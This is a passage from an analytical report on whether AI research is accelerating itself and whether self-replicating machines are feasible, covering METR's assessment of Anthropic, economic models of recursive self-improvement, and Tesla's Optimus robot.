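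METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the speed-up. It credited AI with about 80% of the speed-up, with considerable uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos avanzan al doble de velocidad* (2026). Most of the help came from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because staff gave them quickly in informal polls, and because making individuals faster does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

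METR's estimate does not directly contradict Anthropic's September finding. A doubling is a 100% increase, and 80% of that increase would bring the pace to only about 1.8 times its old level. METR also thought other causes played a large role in late 2025, so AI's contribution grew during the year. METR's data included newer models as well. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, and about 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5. Adding the latest unreleased models raised the figure to 1.9.

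The ranges are wide enough to allow disagreement. If the true speed-up were threefold, AI's 80% share of the increase would make the pace 2.6 times the old one, well past a doubling. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold its own safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration".

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that explaining what drives the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that METR's own team had some disagreements.

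Even with complete data, it would be hard to tell a lasting speedup from a single jump. Suppose a company normally gains 14 points a year and makes one discovery worth another 14. Its progress doubles that year, then returns to normal. Mowshowitz concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit this pattern, with the jump at Claude Mythos. The unreleased models make a lasting speedup more likely, but outsiders cannot test them.

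METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate broader improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. But automating more of the research could speed up progress further.

OpenAI's figures show a much smaller change in capabilities than Anthropic's. According to the Russian report, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. The research group Epoch AI measured 14 points a year since late 2024. Some of this 17% difference may come from using different versions of the index over different periods. OpenAI compares its figure with an industry-wide trend, while METR compares Anthropic with its own past, so part of Anthropic's larger gain may come from catching up with its rivals.

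### When progress feeds itself

A standard model from economics gives an exact condition for progress to keep speeding up. Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much it can achieve with a given amount of computing power, and let R be the amount of research effort. The growth rate of S is then

growth = c × R^λ × S^(−β)

where c is a constant. λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. If it is 0.5, four times the effort doubles the growth rate. β (beta) describes how quickly further improvements get harder. If it is 0.5, the same effort produces half as much growth once S has quadrupled.

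Now suppose that AI does the research, and that better software raises research effort in proportion, so that R = kS for some constant k. Substituting this into the formula gives

growth = c × k^λ × S^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as S rises only if λ is greater than β. If they are equal, growth stays constant, and if λ is smaller, growth slows.

The table shows two illustrative cases and a variant of the second with no AI researchers and constant human effort. In all three, the software takes 12 months to double for the first time.

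| Case | Months for each of the first five doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.8, β = 0.5, AI does the research | 12, 9.7, 7.9, 6.4, 5.2 | 41 |
| λ = 0.4, β = 0.6, AI does the research | 12, 13.8, 15.8, 18.2, 20.9 | 81 |
| λ = 0.4, β = 0.6, constant human effort | 12, 18.2, 27.6, 41.8, 63.3 | 163 |

In the first case, the doublings become so short that the formula reaches infinity after about 64 months, although some physical limit would stop a real system before then. In the second case, AI halves the time needed for five doublings, but each doubling still takes longer than the last. A company could therefore measure a large benefit from AI without being in a self-sustaining loop.

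### How limited computing power weakens the loop

AI research requires chips to test ideas as well as people or agents to think of them. Suppose the number of chips stays fixed and R is the square root of the product of AI labour and the computing power available for experiments. R then rises only with the square root of S, so the exponent in the first case falls from 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 to 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before. If every idea needed a fixed amount of computing power to test, extra AI researchers would eventually add nothing.

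More efficient software can partly make up for this by letting the same chips run more experiments, but only if small experiments predict what will work in large models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that algorithms have improved faster at large scales, by about 2.5 times a year, than at small ones, by about 1.5 times. In the extreme case, better algorithms would bring no further gain until the company had enough chips to use them.

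Nobody has a good measurement of how far AI labour can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues found one attempt, which they describe as inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs, which suggests that experiments use a large share of that computing power.

More money could loosen the limit. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and those help produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues include this second loop in their fuller model but leave it out of their estimate, partly because it works more slowly.

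### An estimate of the loop's strength

Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his co-authors measure the loop in index points. In the terms used above, their condition is

loop strength = (λ ÷ β) × a × b

where a is the proportional increase in research effort from one more index point, and b is how many points the index rises when software efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7. Acceleration sustains itself if the loop strength is greater than 1.

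They estimate b at 6.5 from the historical relationship between computing power and index scores. When growth is steady, λ ÷ β equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so they estimate the ratio at about 1. The loop is therefore self-sustaining only if one more index point raises research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

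Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close Anthropic is by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume AI gave engineers no clear boost at the start of this period and use a later survey in which Anthropic staff reported a fourfold boost. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point. That gives a loop strength of about 0.56, though they think the fourfold figure is probably too high.

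A loop this weak can still have a large effect. If people and new chips make software 1% more efficient, the loop eventually adds another 0.56%, then 0.31%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. METR's rough doubling is therefore compatible with a loop that is not self-sustaining. If the number of people and chips stopped growing, the extra progress would gradually fade.

The estimate depends heavily on its inputs. If research effort quadruples each year while efficiency triples, the threshold rises to about 19% per point. Research effort may well be growing faster than it used to, since OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency across the whole process of building a model improves tenfold each year. That figure would lower the threshold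 to about 7%, below the 9% they calculate, and the loop would already sustain itself.

However, the tenfold figure fits poorly with the rest of the calculation. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. With a b of 6.5, that growth and tenfold efficiency gains should together add about 25 points a year to the index, but Epoch measured 14. Threefold efficiency gains would give about 17.

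### Why some expect the threshold soon

Cunningham and colleagues raise the best objection to their own estimate, which is that the 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so the latest index point probably helps more than the average one. Their model does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

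Anthropic's staff surveys provide similar evidence. Staff reported being 12 times as productive with the best internal model, double the figure they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Taken at face value, that increase would exceed the 15% threshold if the newer model were less than about 4.5 points ahead. But METR's objections to the polls apply here too, and personal productivity is only part of research effort.

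Mowshowitz argues that full recursive self-improvement could arrive in less than a year if current trends continue. He quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research will be almost completely automated by the end of that year. Jack Clark of Anthropic said in May that there was a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. In February, Kwa used a simple model to predict that AI research would be 99% automated in about 2032.

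METR found no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. This gives some support to people who expect a rapid loop, but METR said its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment and it was not confident in the conclusion. Anthropic removed the detailed analysis from the public version.

Forecasts of automation also can't replace the loop estimate, because progress slows in the second case in the table even though AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely at first, in work such as software and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. A narrow loop might also end early. For example, if a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double its speed.

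A direct test would be more informative than further extrapolation. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial that measures how much researchers gain from a more capable model. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so a company could randomly assign research teams one of the two models and see whether teams with the newer one do 15% more research.

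## Telling a technical constraint from an assumption about resources

A trial like that would measure how much a better model helps researchers. Most forecasts about self-replication and self-improvement lack such a measurement and are based on the assumption that money, computing power or time will close the remaining gaps. Whether these resources can close a gap depends on what kind of gap it is.

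| Kind of gap | Example | What more money or computing power can do |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden by physics or logic | Steering a robot on the Moon from Earth without delay | Nothing |
| No known method | Growing a lunar factory from a microscopic seed | Pay for a search that may fail |
| Known method at a cost nobody can now pay | Having a coding agent train a new frontier model in each of 80 rounds | Close the gap |
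| Known and affordable, but not yet done | Printing one Snappy from another for five generations | Close the gap cheaply |

More money can't shorten the 2.6 seconds a radio signal takes to travel to the Moon and back, but designers can sometimes work around such a limit. Metzger and colleagues suggest that an operator on Earth could work in a virtual model of the site while a robot on the Moon copies the operator's movements. This could work for driving screws, but the robot would have to catch a slipping part by itself.

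The microscopic seed is a different case because physics may well allow it. Metzger and colleagues compared it to the single-celled organisms that first colonised the Earth, and rejected it because the necessary nanotechnology did not exist. More money and computing power would only support a search for a way to build it. Suppose there is an even chance that a method exists, and that each $10 million project has a 5% chance of finding it if it does. Twenty projects then have a 32% chance of success. If all 20 fail, the chance that a method exists falls to about 26%, and another 20 projects, costing a further $200 million, have only a 17% chance of success. Real researchers don't know these probabilities in advance, so they can't promise a result for a given sum.

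The coding agent in the table would be a Darwin Gödel Machine that also trained its own model. If one training run cost $500 million, 80 rounds would cost $40 billion. Engineers know how to do the training, so a lab with enough money could run the experiment, but the models might not improve. The printer test, which a Hackaday reader proposed, would require about $1,460 in parts and about 800 hours of printing.

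One project can contain several kinds of gap. At Ellery's price of $2 million per kilogram, delivering one 150-tonne extreme ultraviolet lithography machine to the Moon would cost $300 billion. Even someone who could pay would have to work out how to run and repair it without the technicians and suppliers that support it on Earth.

### Five tests

Anyone who claims that enough resources will close a gap should be able to do five things.

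1. Name the method that the resources will pay for.
2. State the measured return on extra input, such as the gain from doubling research effort.
3. Say which inputs cannot replace one another.
4. Say which steps nobody can hurry.
5. Say what result would show that the resources were not enough.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) answers most of these questions for the claim that better software alone could keep AI progress accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and chips. AI would have to become both more capable, meaning it can do a larger share of research tasks, and more efficient, meaning it gets more work out of each chip.

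Neither can replace the other. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and people must do the rest, then even unlimited computing power cannot raise research output above

maximum output = output of the people alone × (1 − α)^(−1 ÷ (1 − σ))

where σ (sigma) describes how far plentiful work on one task can make up for scarce work on another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, AI that can do half the tasks raises output at most sixfold, and AI that can do 90% raises it at most about 370-fold. But if AI learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips only have more work to share.

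Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of total past research effort doubles this maximum 3.45 times and doubles efficiency 1.07 times. Both figures must stay above 1 for progress to keep accelerating. The efficiency figure is barely above 1 and very uncertain, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. Progress took off in 49% of simulations that allowed for the uncertainty in all the inputs.

The results depended most on how fast efficiency grew. Progress took off in 85% of the fifth of simulations where efficiency grew fastest, but in none of the fifth where it grew most slowly. Published estimates of this growth rate differ by a factor of ten, so better measurements could change the forecast considerably.

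Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that if AI labour is a poor substitute for experiments, software alone can set off an intelligence explosion only when each advance speeds up the next so much that a constant number of human researchers would have set one off anyway.

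Some steps cannot be hurried. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) studies how long each round of the feedback loop takes. Redesigning a scaffold can take seconds, improving pre-training takes months, and developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography could take decades. In some models of AI progress, capability becomes infinite on a particular date. Ord shows that this requires the time per round to shrink towards zero, however large each gain is.

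If the first round of self-improvement takes 12 months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, an infinite number of rounds would fit into 24 months. If no round can take less than a month, only five fit, followed by one a month. That could still be very fast, since a 10% gain per round would more than triple capability in a year. Ord thinks a minimum time per round is likely. The loops that take seconds change only a small part of the system, so he expects their gains to run out quickly unless the model itself improves.

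### Robots that build lithography machines

Metzger and colleagues predicted that after "another couple of decades" of progress in robotics, robots would build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. The latest sources they cite date from 2012, so that period won't end until the early 2030s.

The paper relied on a model that assumes every generation of machines meets its targets, and on field tests in Hawaii in 2008 and 2010. The only chemical plants NASA had tested by then were basic ones for making oxygen. The paper predicted that adapting other industrial processes to the Moon "should not be difficult".

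The robots' skill is an assumption taken from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who described levels of robot ability and predicted when each would arrive.

| Level | What the robot can do | Expected by |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard | Identify objects by their function | 2020 |
| Mouse | Learn from simple positive and negative feedback | 2030 |
| Monkey | Keep a mental model of the world and of others in it | 2040 |
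| Human | Reason abstractly and handle the unexpected | 2050 |

Metzger and colleagues expected cheap processors to be fast enough for human-level robots by 2023, but they didn't expect the robots themselves until 2050. The 27 years between are for finding the software, which requires a method that is still unknown. Their 2050 date assumes that time alone is enough to find it.

In Metzger and colleagues' plan, lithography machines first appear in Generation 4.0, when the robots have reached only the mouse level. People supervise these robots closely and sometimes operate them from Earth, so the robots would not be working as human technicians do. Even a robot as skilled as a technician would replace only the labour. A lunar factory would still have to make the mirrors and lasers that ASML buys from specialised suppliers, or do without them. Metzger and colleagues reduce the difficulty by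 accepting cruder chips at first, which makes their prediction more plausible than it would be if the factory had to copy ASML's machine.

Moravec's prediction can be partly tested by its dates, since robots that miss them would count against it. The plan's targets for making electronics don't provide such a test, because Metzger and colleagues would respond to a missed target by slowing the industry's growth.

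AI has not followed Moravec's order since then. Language models already do some abstract reasoning, which he placed last, while the robots in replication experiments still assemble parts that people supply. Robots could first try to build a lithography machine on Earth, where spare parts and expert help are close by, but apparently none has done so.

### "No fundamental hindrances"

Ellery made a narrower claim in 2016, after describing the problems with his motors. He expected printing a motor to be "a lengthy process" but saw "no fundamental hindrances".

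Taken literally, this means only that nothing in physics or logic forbids a printed motor, which is easy to accept because ordinary motors exist and printers can already shape metal and plastic. It doesn't mean that anyone knows how to print one. Ellery did describe a method, in which a printer would alternate between an electron beam for the metal layers and a plastic nozzle for the insulation, with both tools mounted on a carousel or belt. He had not tried it, and he noted that metals and plastics need such different printing conditions that combining them was not yet feasible with laser printing.

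He did not give a measure of progress, such as how much closer each of his prototypes had come to the goal, or say what result would make him give up. The printer would assemble parts with a motorised wrist, which he called in principle "a variation of a 3-D printing head". That covers the movements, but assembly also requires noticing that a part has jammed and working out what to do.

Ellery's claim about motors has held up fairly well. Ten years later, Cañada and colleagues printed an almost complete linear motor, though not with the electron beam he had named. Their motor also contains hard magnets, whereas Ellery had planned to use only coils because lunar soil has too little of the rare earths that strong magnets require. A printed motor does not establish his broader conclusion that complete self-replicating machines were "within reach".

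### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) examines the claim that self-improving AI will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people through a long period of accelerating growth. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence. He points out that accelerating growth often stops, and gives the example of a 1960 model that predicted an infinite world population by 2026.

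His best evidence is that research gets harder as it advances. He cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The research effort needed to sustain that pace rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. In medicine, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s.

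Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Physical limits will eventually slow progress too. The smallest transistors are about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more densely makes chips harder to cool. He also notes that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in chess ratings, weather forecasting and several other tasks.

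The most important reply concerns the rising difficulty of research. Thorstad wrote in a blog post that if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, the doublings will slow down even when AI does all the research. A commenter on *Summary*, a forum post about his paper, replied that this does not follow, because the AI's research output could grow faster than the difficulty. The commenter added that the paper itself avoids this mistake.

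The chip figures support the commenter. Research effort grew 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings, and in the same 43 years the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. That is about five doublings of transistors for each doubling of effort. If research effort had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, progress would have accelerated despite the rising difficulty.

Chipmakers have used their chips to design better ones without setting off runaway progress. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam on the example of Intel. Faster chips improved Intel's simulations and design software, but the company's growth slowed as it got larger. A likely reason is that Intel also needed engineers and factories, which did not multiply along with its transistors. Vinding expects the same to happen with AI, because a million times as many software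 developers would soon run short of hardware and energy.

Eth and Davidson reply in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient and could keep doing so. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) finds the evidence on returns to software research inconclusive but recommends preparing for a possible intelligence explosion. It also cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of machines reaching a high level of intelligence.

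Physical limits show that growth must stop, but not when. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the best achievable silicon chip, the best possible neural network and the lack of training data in some fields. A system could reach one of these ceilings soon, or only after it had become far more capable than people.

The argument from linear gains is weaker than it looks, because whether gains are linear depends on the scale used to measure them. Ord explains that chess ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds of winning. This undermines Thorstad's evidence against an intelligence explosion but doesn't support one, since nobody has shown which scale measures intelligence.

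Thorstad is right that advocates of an explosion carry the burden of proof, and Tadepalli's even odds suggest they have not met it. But rising research costs alone do not show that self-improvement must slow down. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, another forum post, argues that current claims rest on weak data and that targeted experiments would help. One commenter would rather study what stops AI from doing particular research tasks, such as the amount of data it needs to learn them.

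### "Not demonstrated" does not mean "impossible"

Thorstad says explicitly that his arguments do not show that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible. When a system fails a test completely, it is easy to forget that the failure does not show physical impossibility either.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests AI systems in unfamiliar, game-like environments without telling them the rules. People can solve every environment. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard scaffold, which is the fairest comparison. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a scaffold that included OpenAI's features for managing the model's context.

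The March score was good evidence that the models of the time could not do the task, but it did little to show that no method existed. Anyone who had called the task impossible for language models would have been proved wrong within six months. The September results also suggest that much of the remaining gap came from the scaffold, which developers can change without training a new model.

A missing demonstration counts more against a claim the harder people have tried to produce one. In the example of the $10 million projects, 20 failures reduced the chance that a method existed from 50% to 26%. If nobody had tried, it would have stayed at 50%. No one appears to have funded a serious attempt at the last phase of NASA's 1980 programme, in which a factory copies itself from soil and ore. The absence of such a factory is therefore only weak evidence against its feasibility, and no evidence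 for it.

We also can't assume that AI will progress as rapidly in mining or chipmaking as it has on ARC-AGI-3. In a game, the system can see whether it has succeeded and can restart with almost no time or effort. An advanced chip takes about three months to make, and in that time a program that made one move a second could make nearly 8 million. A drill that breaks in unexpected rock stays broken until someone repairs it. Ord notes that much recent progress in AI has come from training on tasks whose answers a program can check, and that performance may level off where no such check exists.

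Some industrial work can be checked quickly. Design software can test a circuit before anyone makes it, which helps explain how OpenAI's models could improve circuit designs. A good simulator could likewise let a robot practise digging, as long as the simulated soil behaves like the real thing. A developer could test whether better benchmark scores carry over to industrial work by putting a new model in charge of the same mine or production line as the old one. The developer would then compare how much ore or how many working chips each produces per hour of human help.

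## A full assessment of one proposal: humanoid robots that build themselves

Tesla is developing Optimus, a two-legged robot with five-fingered hands, for general industrial work. In February 2026 a user of the social network X asked whether plans to launch huge amounts of AI computing into space were how von Neumann probes, spacecraft that copy themselves, would start. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, agreed that it was possible. He called Optimus the first von Neumann machine and said it would be able to build a civilisation "by itself on any viable planet" (Finviz, 2026). In another post, quoted by Webull, he described a starting set of about a million robots and 1 gigawatt of solar power that could copy itself "entirely from local materials".

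### A weak reading and a strong one

The proposal has a weak reading, in which robots will work on the production line that makes robots, and a strong reading, in which robots will make more robots from raw material without people.

The weak reading is already partly true. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, note that industrial robot arms help to make other robots. But work on the final production line is a small part of what goes into a robot. They estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 staff. At 2,000 hours a year each, that is 8 to 24 hours of work per robot. If a robot costs $30,000 and labour costs $30 an hour, this work makes up roughly 1–2% of the cost. Robots could do all of it and still depend on outside suppliers for almost everything else.

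To test the strong reading, we need a boundary, a list of permitted inputs and a number of generations. In Musk's first post, the boundary seems to include only Optimus. In the other, it includes a million robots and their power supply, which is more reasonable because a single robot could not run both a mine and a chip plant. The permitted inputs are sunlight and whatever the planet contains. Musk doesn't specify a number of generations, but the minimum is two, because the first set has to build a second, which has to build a third.

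Musk has spoken of Optimus as a 70-kilogram robot, so a million would weigh 70,000 tonnes, 700 times as much as NASA's lunar seed. The power supply per tonne is similar, at about 14 kilowatts for the robots and 17 kilowatts for the seed. But the seed's 100 tonnes included chemical plants and machines for making parts. The set Musk describes includes neither, so the robots would have to build them first.

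### What Tesla had built by October 2026

Tesla has not said how many Optimus robots it has made. In July it was still installing the production line at Fremont, California, according to its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026). Production began in October. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) reports that Tesla described the line as in its "initial ramp" and gave no unit count or price. Denain and Rivière estimate that all manufacturers together made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Most could do little useful work, and customers bought them mainly for research or marketing.

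The first robots from Fremont will go to what Tesla calls the Optimus Academy, where they will practise tasks and collect training data before Tesla gives them jobs in its factories. On Tesla's July 2026 earnings call, Musk said that no humanoid robot could yet do generalised tasks, and that the robots in impressive online videos were following a fixed program or under remote control. In October he promised a video of Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed in advance, but an independent test would be stronger evidence.

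Musk said on the July call that there was no supply chain for Optimus, so Tesla had to create one or make the parts itself. *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that Tesla still has about 10,000 components and production details to sort out, and that limited supplies of rare-earth magnets from China are a problem. *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*, from the Tesla news site Teslarati, names the Chinese companies Tuopu, Joyson and Sanhua as partners for mass-producing components.

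Tesla makes battery cells and has started refining lithium, though the plans in its July update are for vehicle and energy-storage cells. It has no working chip plant yet. Tesla is building a development plant in Austin, Texas, and plans to start commissioning the equipment in 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). Musk told investors that without a much larger plant, which he calls Terafab, a shortage of AI chips would limit Optimus production.

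Tesla also plans to make some circuit boards for the next version of Optimus in-house, according to Statementdog's Chinese summary of the July call, *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). This would increase Tesla's closure, but it would increase the robots' closure only if robots made the boards.

### How earlier targets turned out

In 2022 Musk spoke of making possibly millions of robots, each costing less than $20,000 (Fortune, 2022). His target for 2025 was 5,000 robots, which Tesla probably missed, according to Andrew Hawkins of The Verge. Hawkins also reported that Tesla planned to unveil the mass-production version in the first quarter of 2026 and start its first production line by the end of the year. Tesla started the production line on time. But in October it had still not shown the newest version publicly, according to iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana*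 (2026).

Musk now hopes to make 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027, though he says reaching this rate will take at least a year and perhaps longer. cash.ch's *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern* (2026) reports that parts of the design are still changing. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, names hands, durability and AI as the remaining difficulties. Musk also has a financial reason to sound confident, since he expects Optimus to account for 80% of Tesla's value someday (Fortune, 2025).

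If Tesla made 20,000 humanoids a week, it would make more each week than the whole world made in 2025. The tightest limit on parts is probably reducers, the gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière assume that each humanoid needs six planetary reducers, one of the main types, and put world output at about 3 million a year. A million robots a year would need 6 million, about twice that output. Tesla's target therefore depends on more than its own factory, though it could use a different design or help suppliers expand.

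### The completed assessment

The table applies the strong reading to the robots, not to Tesla. "None reported" means that Tesla has not announced any contribution from Optimus, which is weaker evidence than a measurement of zero. The classification of each gap is a judgement based on the evidence so far.

| Input | Present source | Share the robots supply | Kind of gap | What would change the entry |
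|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Mines and refineries that people run | None reported | No known method without people | Robots dig and refine the metal for one robot, with all human help recorded |
| Parts | Tesla and outside suppliers | None reported | Known and affordable for simple parts, no known method for the full list without people | Robots make a working joint from metal bars |
| Chips | Outside chipmakers | None reported | No known method without people | Robots run and repair a chip plant long enough to make a batch |
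| Energy | The grid, and batteries from factories that people run | None reported | Known and affordable for installing solar panels, no known method for making them without people | Robots make and install the panels that power them |
| Assembly | People and conventional machines | None reported | No known method for a whole humanoid without people | An Optimus assembles a working Optimus from supplied parts |
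| Repair | Technicians | None reported | Known and affordable for swapping modules, no known method for unfamiliar faults | Robots keep one another working for a year without a technician |
| Information | Engineers, data centres and human demonstrations | Some training data planned, from practice | Known and affordable for copying software, no known method for teaching general physical work | Robots do unfamiliar factory jobs from instructions alone, in a test run by outsiders |
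| Design improvement | Tesla's engineers | None reported | No known method for a whole robot, though AI has improved chip circuits | An AI system's design outlasts the engineers' version in a durability test that people set in advance |

Musk would attribute several of these gaps to a lack of time. He proposes that robots learn general work through practice, and he gives the end of 2027 as the date for fixing the design and its durability. His claim would be more convincing with a measurement of how much the robots learn from practice, such as the number of new tasks per thousand hours. Durability tests are also hard to speed up, because engineers have to either wait for parts to wear out or show that a faster test gives the same result.

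People already know how to run mines, chip plants and solar factories, and most of the gaps exist because nobody knows how to run all of them without human workers. A robot that could do any manual job would therefore change most of the entries at once.

### An economy that already copies itself

This leads to the strongest argument for self-replicating robots. The world's industries already make all the machines they use, including the machines that make other machines. Nobody needs to fit a mine, a chip plant and a motor factory into a 100-tonne seed, because those industries already exist. The main input industry cannot make is workers. If robots could replace them, the economy as a whole would be a self-replicating machine.

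The argument works, but it expands the replicator to include an entire industrial economy, with the robots supplying the part that used to be missing. It supports the claim that robots could multiply on Earth without human labour, which falls between the weak and strong readings. It does not show that a million robots could do the same on a planet with no factories.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar (2025) call the resulting growth *The industrial explosion*. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates its speed from US government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. Companion tables record the equipment and buildings each industry uses.

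A version with a single industry shows how the calculation works:

growth rate = s × (1 − a) ÷ k

Here a is the share of output that the economy uses up in production and in replacing worn-out machines, s is the share of the remainder that it invests in new capacity, and k is the value of the machines and buildings needed to produce one unit of output per year.

Suppose a is 0.4 and k is 0.85. If 5% of net output goes into new capacity and people consume the rest, the economy grows by about 3.5% a year and doubles in 20 years. If all net output goes into new capacity, growth rises to about 71% a year, compounded continuously, and output doubles in about a year. Today's economy has little reason to invest that much because nobody would be available to run the extra machines, a limit that robots would remove.

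Binder makes the full calculation with 402 industries, using von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can expand. He finds that a fully automated economy using 2017 American production methods could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive would not change the growth rate much, because they are a small fraction of total output.

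Growth would start more slowly because today's economy mostly makes consumer goods and services, and it has few robots and too few of the tools needed to make them. Binder expects total output to take several years to double the first time, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions a year.

Denain and Rivière are more cautious, partly because they assume people still run the factories. They think that if demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million.

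Some estimates of the doubling time are much shorter. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses the case for doubling times of a week. It describes three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then machines copy themselves without human labour, and finally factories build things atom by atom. A reader of *The industrial explosion* suggested using living things, since fruit flies can double their total mass in one to three days. Biology shows that fast copying is physically possible, but no known method would let a factory copy itself that quickly. Binder's estimate has a firmer basis because it uses measurements of real industries.

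Even so, nobody has observed an economy like the one Binder describes. His calculation assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost, and he writes that current systems are not close to it. He argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because some of those jobs require spatial reasoning and real-time control. That is a plausible prediction about robots, but it cannot be checked against the tables.

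### Mining, permits, energy and hands

Critics of the industrial explosion argue that the physical world would hold it back. Binder replies that mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would have little effect. A tenfold increase would raise total costs by about 9%. However, a material's cost doesn't show how much production depends on it. Magnets may be a small part of a robot's price, but a motor designed around them doesn't work without them. Engineers can design a different motor, though that takes time.

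Permits would cause delays too. Suppose an economy could double every year, but each new plant had to wait two years for approval after its machines were ready. The doubling time would then be two years. Binder accepts that regulation would slow growth, but thinks stopping it would be very hard because a country that allowed the robots would become much richer than its rivals. His economic data cannot settle that political forecast. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory now takes 6 to 9 months to build in China if money is no object, and usually more than two years elsewhere.

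The economy would also need more electricity as it grew. Binder estimates that generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the economy's doubling time to nearly two years at today's costs. Energy would therefore slow the growth he forecasts but not prevent it.

Dexterity is harder to assess. Binder points out that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, which suggests that robots lack good control more than good hardware. He adds that amputees do farm work and welding with simple two-pronged hooks, and that factories could redesign jobs to suit machines. In 2022 the robotics expert Cynthia Yeung questioned Optimus's five-fingered hand, since warehouse robots manage with two or three fingers. Musk wants a hand at least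 as dexterous as a person's, and Denain and Rivière report that the current one has about 50 actuators, the devices that move its joints.

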